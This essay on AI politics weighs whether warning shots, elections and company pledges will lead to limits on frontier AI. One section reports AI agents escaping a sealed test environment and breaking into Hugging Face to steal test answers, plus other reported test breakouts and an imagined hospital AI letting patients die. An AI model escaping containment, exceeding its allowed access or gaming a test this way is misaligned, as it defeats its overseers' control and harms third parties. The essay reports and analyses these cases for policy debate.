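Nuclear weapons are the best example of governments succeeding at a harder task after failing at an easier one, since stopping the spread of the bomb was surely harder than stopping a few virologists. Soares's defenders answer that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure their allies. Yudkowsky adds that nuclear bombs did not make money for their owners, whereas AI becomes more profitable as it gets stronger, and nobody knows at what point it becomes deadly. Yudkowsky's answer seems better, because it explains why AI might be hard to restrict even for governments that are competent at other things.

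Covid is also a single case. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to act on 60 per cent of clear warnings or on 10 per cent. One failure lowers the probability of the 60 per cent rate from 50 to 31 per cent. One success, such as the drug law, would then raise it to 73 per cent. Commenters on Soares's essay listed other successes, including the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the securing of Soviet nuclear materials in the 1990s. The estimate depends heavily on which cases people count, and nobody has counted them systematically.

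lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argued that Covid was the wrong kind of disaster. A natural disease leaves the public with nobody obvious to blame, but a company's accident gives journalists and politicians a culprit. After the Three Mile Island accident, which did not conclusively kill anyone, regulation made new American reactors uneconomic. lc expected AI companies to get something like the response to the September 11 attacks, mistakes included. Regulation was only one cause of the reactors' decline, but the point about blame is a good one. lc also thought such a disaster unlikely, because an AI able to kill millions could probably kill everyone.

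People can assign blame for a disaster only if its cause is clear, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that it will be when AI is responsible. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* she imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty update, while some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story. Slightly similar confusion followed outages that disrupted email, banking and air travel in November 2026. Some people connected them with AI, but the director of national intelligence said that they were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated foreign operation, according to Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Even if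 he was right, a real AI attack might look similar in its first week.

A shock can also push governments to race for a dangerous technology instead of restricting it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as a shock that moved institutions when forecasts had not. The budget of America's National Science Foundation tripled by 1959. But Americans responded by racing harder, and a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might likewise persuade a government that it needs a stronger AI than its rival's.

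The last reply is that Soares gave up on governments before anyone had really tried to persuade them. People with policy experience asked him which campaigns had failed, and he gave few examples. One said that activists normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, and cited the campaign to let Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate drug prices, which took eight years and $100 million. The reply is fair, but the danger may arrive before a campaign that long could succeed.

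Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments would have to do far better on AI than any government has done on anything, and that the failure over virus research gave no sign that they would. He accepted that a warning shot might help, but expected it to be decisive only if the world was already close to handling AI well. On this view, the drug law does not refute his argument, because regulating pills was much easier than regulating AI.

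By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky held a position close to Kingdon's. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they wrote that a shock is useful only to people who have prepared for it. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the September 11 attacks gave them the chance, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. But Soares and Yudkowsky expect the disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, so developers could blame terrorists or say that a smarter model would not have made the mistake.

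### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much clearer warning than Elmore's hospitals came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could find and exploit security holes. The test was supposed to stay inside a sealed computing environment, but the AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were behind it, according to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?* OpenAI had deliberately left off some safeguards for the test, Branch (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.

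The incident met lc's conditions because the culprit had confessed and nobody could blame terrorists. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken out of tests and got into outside systems three times. The main difference from thalidomide is that nobody was hurt.

| | After the break-in | After the elections |
|---|---|---|
| What people said | Senators of both parties demanded answers from OpenAI; Amodei and Altman called for slower development; Trump rejected new limits | Democrats promised to make AI a priority; Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China |
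| What legislators proposed | A power to shut models down; compulsory testing before release; security standards for AI agents | A stricter FRONTIER Act; a review of powerful models before release |
| What companies did | Paused some training; signed a voluntary accord | Little that is public so far |
| What became binding | No federal law limiting frontier models | Data-centre measures that voters passed; a federal rule on renting chips to Chinese developers |

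Members of Congress reacted quickly. Vesti.bg's *Моделите на OpenAI „се освободиха“ и извършиха кибератака*, drawing on Politico, reports that Senator Mark Warner cited the break-in as the reason for secure testing with government involvement. He had set out a bill requiring tests before release that same week. Representative Lori Trahan used Anthropic's admission to press for hearings and a vote on the FRONTIER Act, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. She had published a first draft of her rules in June, so the incident gave her a new argument for an existing proposal, as Kingdon would expect.

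In September the subject spread to a Senate subcommittee and a California court, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and on 30 September his subcommittee held a hearing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. An advocacy group also asked the California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. A judge could grant that order under existing law, without a vote in Congress.

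Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards. By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's admission, neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill limiting frontier models. Kennedy had signed the drug law in 87 days, but by then Kefauver had been at work for nearly three years and had the president's support.

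In mid-September, Amodei and Altman both publicly called for AI development to slow down, with Amodei citing the break-in and AI's growing ability to build better AI. On 14 September Trump dismissed the idea of new guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. The voluntary accord followed two weeks later.

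The companies reacted faster than the government. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September it paused training again after further incidents, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. This supports Soares's view that the best companies are closer to an adequate response than the best governments. But OpenAI itself decided what to pause and what counted as safe enough to resume, and it had lost control of its own agents in July. Few companies would pause for long while their competitors continued.

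The break-in is therefore decent evidence that a clear incident with no victims does not lead to a quick federal law when the president is hostile to one, but weak evidence about what would follow an AI accident that killed people. It also counts a little against Soares and Yudkowsky's prediction that companies would respond to a disaster by asking to go faster, since two of the leading companies asked for a slower pace.

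### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some advocates called the vote the "AI election".

That name is an overstatement. The CBS exit poll also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. When asked for their most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Roughly six in ten said Trump was a factor in their vote. Voters can easily call something a major factor when a pollster mentions it, so these answers are better evidence that voters dislike AI than that they chose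 candidates because of it.

Voters also seem to have been thinking more about data centres than about dangerous models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this does not show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

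Voters made the strictest new rules. They approved 40 of 41 data-centre measures by The Conversation's count, including a ban on building data centres in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. This is the fastest that complaints about AI have become binding restrictions so far, and no legislature or governor could stop the measures.

The election made it much easier to end a filibuster, but overriding a veto is still hard. Trump promised during the campaign to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding him would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*) that Trump might still be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day". Trump does change his mind often, but that means he could also go back on a promise to sign a bill.

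Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. A new select committee on AI would take the subject away from the committees that handle it now, which Baumgartner and Jones would regard as a typical step towards big change. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety is more promising. It plans to investigate why AI systems malfunction and report to Congress. If it works, it could shorten the period of confusion that Elmore describes.

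Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign of at least $1 million to halt frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director told the Associated Press that support for unrestrained AI would eventually "break dramatically". The freeze movement won a non-binding vote in the House in 1983 but lost in the Senate, and both superpowers went on building weapons.

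### What the next two years could show

Two years is a reasonable period for testing whether a disaster or an election has changed the politics. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and Democrats won the presidency and larger majorities that November. Congress passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, 22 months after the collapse. The act got exactly the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have until January 2029, but without a friendly president.

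The best evidence for the optimists would be a federal law that lets an official stop a frontier model, especially if it passed soon after a new incident and kept its strictest clause. A law that required only audits and incident reports would show that attention produces legislation, but it would not restrict the technology. Chip controls in the annual defence bill would show that a scandal can bring binding rules, though many Republicans already wanted these controls.

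If an AI accident killed many people, investigators quickly identified the cause, and Congress still passed no binding limit within a year, that would be strong evidence for Soares. Two years with neither a shock nor a law would be much weaker evidence, because the theory of sudden change predicts little movement in such periods. A veto of a bill that had passed both chambers would be evidence that politics is unreliable. But it would also mean that the public and most legislators had come to support limits, which would matter a great deal in the 2028 presidential election.

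Soares could reasonably say that even a law like the FRONTIER Act falls far short of what superintelligence would require. A better test for both sides is whether any government, for safety reasons, stops a leading company from training or releasing a model it wants to sell and keeps the restriction in place for a year. The US government held back two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 but lifted the controls within weeks.

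## Whether pessimism about politics settles what to do

Even if governments will probably not adopt effective limits on frontier AI in time, that does not settle what to do, because the alternatives might be even less likely to work, or might do less good if they did. People who roughly share this forecast disagree about the right response. Koonin would stop trying to prevent the development of more capable models. In 2022, Soares wanted to rely less on governments and more on companies. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban anyway, because he thinks nothing less would be enough.

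### Koonin's agenda

Koonin wants governments to admit that they cannot control AI development worldwide and to focus on what they can do. The United States would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. Like a bank examiner, this body could demand fixes before a problem became a public crisis, but it would not approve models before release. Governments would also protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. They would fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave, partly because this could make oversight easier later.

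Koonin would seek narrow international bans on uses of AI that do great harm and little good. He proposes banning weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is the screening of DNA orders against lists of dangerous pathogens, which burdens honest customers very little. He also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI as a goal in itself. If capable AI is coming anyway, he would rather its developers answered to a democracy.

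Most of this needs politics too. Congress has not passed even a disclosure law for frontier models. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, one of his candidates for a narrow ban, ended in November without a commitment to binding rules. Few people oppose defences against attack, but they cost money and few people lobby for them. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. None of that money was left in the reduced version that Congress passed in 2022, while Covid was still spreading.

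The American lead is the easy part to adopt, since the developers, the Defense Department and the president all want it. A government under ordinary pressure might therefore adopt it and neglect the records, the defences and the treaties. Koonin gives no reason to expect that his own proposals would not be weakened.

He also argues that supervision works on banks because they need charters and deposit insurance, whereas an AI developer that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model. If so, developers could escape his examiners too. He probably exaggerates how easily a company that depends on American investors, customers and chips could leave. But if developers can't easily leave, rules stricter than his would also be easier to enforce.

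### Companies in place of governments

Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger explained that, in their view, improving governments might still help a little, but a plan is better if it can work without them. For example, a company can stop training a model immediately, without a legislature's approval.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt to make a company promise to pause. The first version, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote always let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February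 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave technical and political reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and government action on safety had "moved slowly". It also seemed impossible for one company to provide the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

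Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though this promise holds only while Anthropic keeps a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Neither promise applies in a close race against rivals with weak safety measures.

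Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge had also distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Regulators might conclude from the change that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and he agreed.

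This is strong evidence against relying on companies alone, because it comes from someone who helped invent these policies. He is not neutral, since the revision freed his employer from a burdensome promise. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

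Williams and Freund came to think the change was defensible, because an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for strong regulation than it has. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, an automated way of finding holes in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. This shows that a company can keep public promises it chose because they looked achievable, but it is little evidence about whether a company would keep promises that would make it fall behind its competitors.

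At the end of November Anthropic did slow down a little. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. No incident prompted the delay, and more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, but its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Although share prices move for many reasons, investors evidently did not panic about the delay.

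A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when a few months separate the leading American companies. But it is short enough that Anthropic can expect to stay among them, so it hardly contradicts Karnofsky.

The announcement came in an essay about legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks for laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and the pace of development. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block training and internal use as well as sales. This would be a full technology restriction, and Congress would have to pass it. Amodei's company strategy may also make the race worse. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its standards, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's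 own race towards superintelligence encourages them to race too.

### A treaty because nothing else would do

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) starts from what would be enough to prevent extinction, rather than what is politically likely. He proposes gathering the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. MIRI's draft agreement sets out the details. He argues that a ban that left out one country would fail, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere.

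He rejects the company route because everyone in the industry is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Closing one coal power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people at risk, only delay their deaths a little.

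Yudkowsky gives the same answer to anyone who concludes that violence is justified if politics fails. Earlier in 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky wrote that hurting one executive would not stop AI and would turn the public against the people trying to stop it.

His argument shows at most that a universal ban is necessary, not that it is attainable. As evidence that one is possible, he points to the slow spread of nuclear weapons, but by his own standard a ban on superintelligence that worked only as well as the nuclear treaty would be a failure.

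### A comparison with invented numbers

A strict rule that will probably fail can still be a better aim than a weak one that is more likely to pass. Suppose a campaign for a strict rule has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the rule would remove 90 per cent of the danger. The campaign then removes 4.5 per cent of the danger on average (0.05 × 90). Suppose a campaign for a weak rule has a 50 per cent chance. Because it is ten times as likely to succeed, it does better if its rule would remove more than a tenth as much of the danger, which is 9 per cent.

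People can also campaign for both a strict rule and a weak one, and the weak rule then matters only if the strict one fails. The table shows the average percentage of the danger removed.

| Danger the weak rule would remove | Strict campaign only | Weak campaign only | Both, neither affecting the other | Both, but the weak rule's chance falls to 25% | Both, but the strict rule's chance falls to 1% |
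|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 9% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 10.8 |

If neither campaign affects the other, running both is always best. Someone who thinks a weak rule would remove a fifth of the danger should drop the strict campaign only if it greatly reduces the weak rule's chance of passing, for example by half. Someone who thinks a weak rule would remove only 2 per cent of the danger gains almost nothing by adding the weak campaign, and loses more than half of the benefit if that campaign makes a strict rule much less likely.

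The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky is largely about the first column. Yudkowsky thinks partial measures against superintelligence are worth close to nothing. Karnofsky rejects the idea that the world must either do dramatically better on safety or face near-certain disaster, so he values small reductions in risk. Political science can't settle who is right, because the answer depends on how AI goes wrong.

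Political evidence does bear on the other columns. Karnofsky fears that demanding too much for a modest gain in safety causes a backlash against safety work in general. California is some evidence against this, since legislators passed SB 53 only a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. On the other hand, a weak rule may make a strict one harder to pass. The partial test ban seems to have had this effect, though the AI disclosure laws have not so far.

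The 5 per cent is a guess. As with Pressman and Wildavsky's clearances, different assumptions about each stage can give a much lower or higher figure.

### When a partial rule does harm

The table assumes that a weak rule removes at least some danger. Koonin thinks some rules would increase it, such as a treaty that open democracies would honour and authoritarian states could ignore. If such a rule increased the danger by 5 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of passing it would be worth minus 2.5 on the table's scale.

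Anthropic used nearly the same argument about companies when it dropped its pledge. Yudkowsky also agrees that a rule binding only some developers is no solution, but he thinks it merely fails, because a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Koonin thinks the harm depends on who is ahead. Readers who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have less reason to accept Koonin's objection than those who mainly fear China.

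Whether a partial rule backfires also depends on how much it slows the developers it binds, compared with their lead. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. A national rule that delayed every American developer by two months would leave them all ahead of China. A company that was delayed that long alone might fall behind its American rivals, and a two-year national pause would give up the lead. The objection is therefore strong against one company's pledge or a long pause by one country, but much weaker against a licence that takes 60 days.

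Legislators could also copy the first of Anthropic's promises and write a rule that binds only while American developers are clearly ahead. Developers would then have an incentive to claim that their lead was shrinking, so someone independent would have to measure it.

### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

Suppose a strict law has a 2 per cent chance of passing if 100 people work for it and a 10 per cent chance if 10,000 do. If everyone hears that the chance is 2 per cent, few people join and the law probably fails, which seems to confirm the forecast. Such a forecast means little unless readers know how much effort the forecaster assumed.

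Critics of Anthropic's revision made a similar complaint. They said the company blamed the political climate even though Amodei, one of the people with the most influence on that climate, keeps saying that a pause is infeasible. Other advocates complain that researchers who used to call for binding rules now recommend voluntary guidelines because they think nothing else can pass.

There is a little evidence that effort can influence legislators. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a clause banning exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks it plausible that his words had some effect, and he was surprised at how sensible politicians could be. But passing a law is far harder than changing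 a draft, and the ban would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

Gloomy forecasts can also provoke effort, as Kennedy's forecast about nuclear weapons did. But he was warning of a danger, and pessimism about whether politics can deal with a danger seems more likely to make people give up. Amodei has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature whom two hobbits try to rouse in *The Lord of the Rings*. They succeed, but only after their enemy has felled part of the forest.

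Hiding a low estimate of a law's chances to keep people's spirits up would be a mistake, because people who expected the law might neglect the technical work and defences they would need without it. Pessimists also do not always give up. Yudkowsky has been among the most pessimistic writers on AI for years, and he is still campaigning for a treaty.
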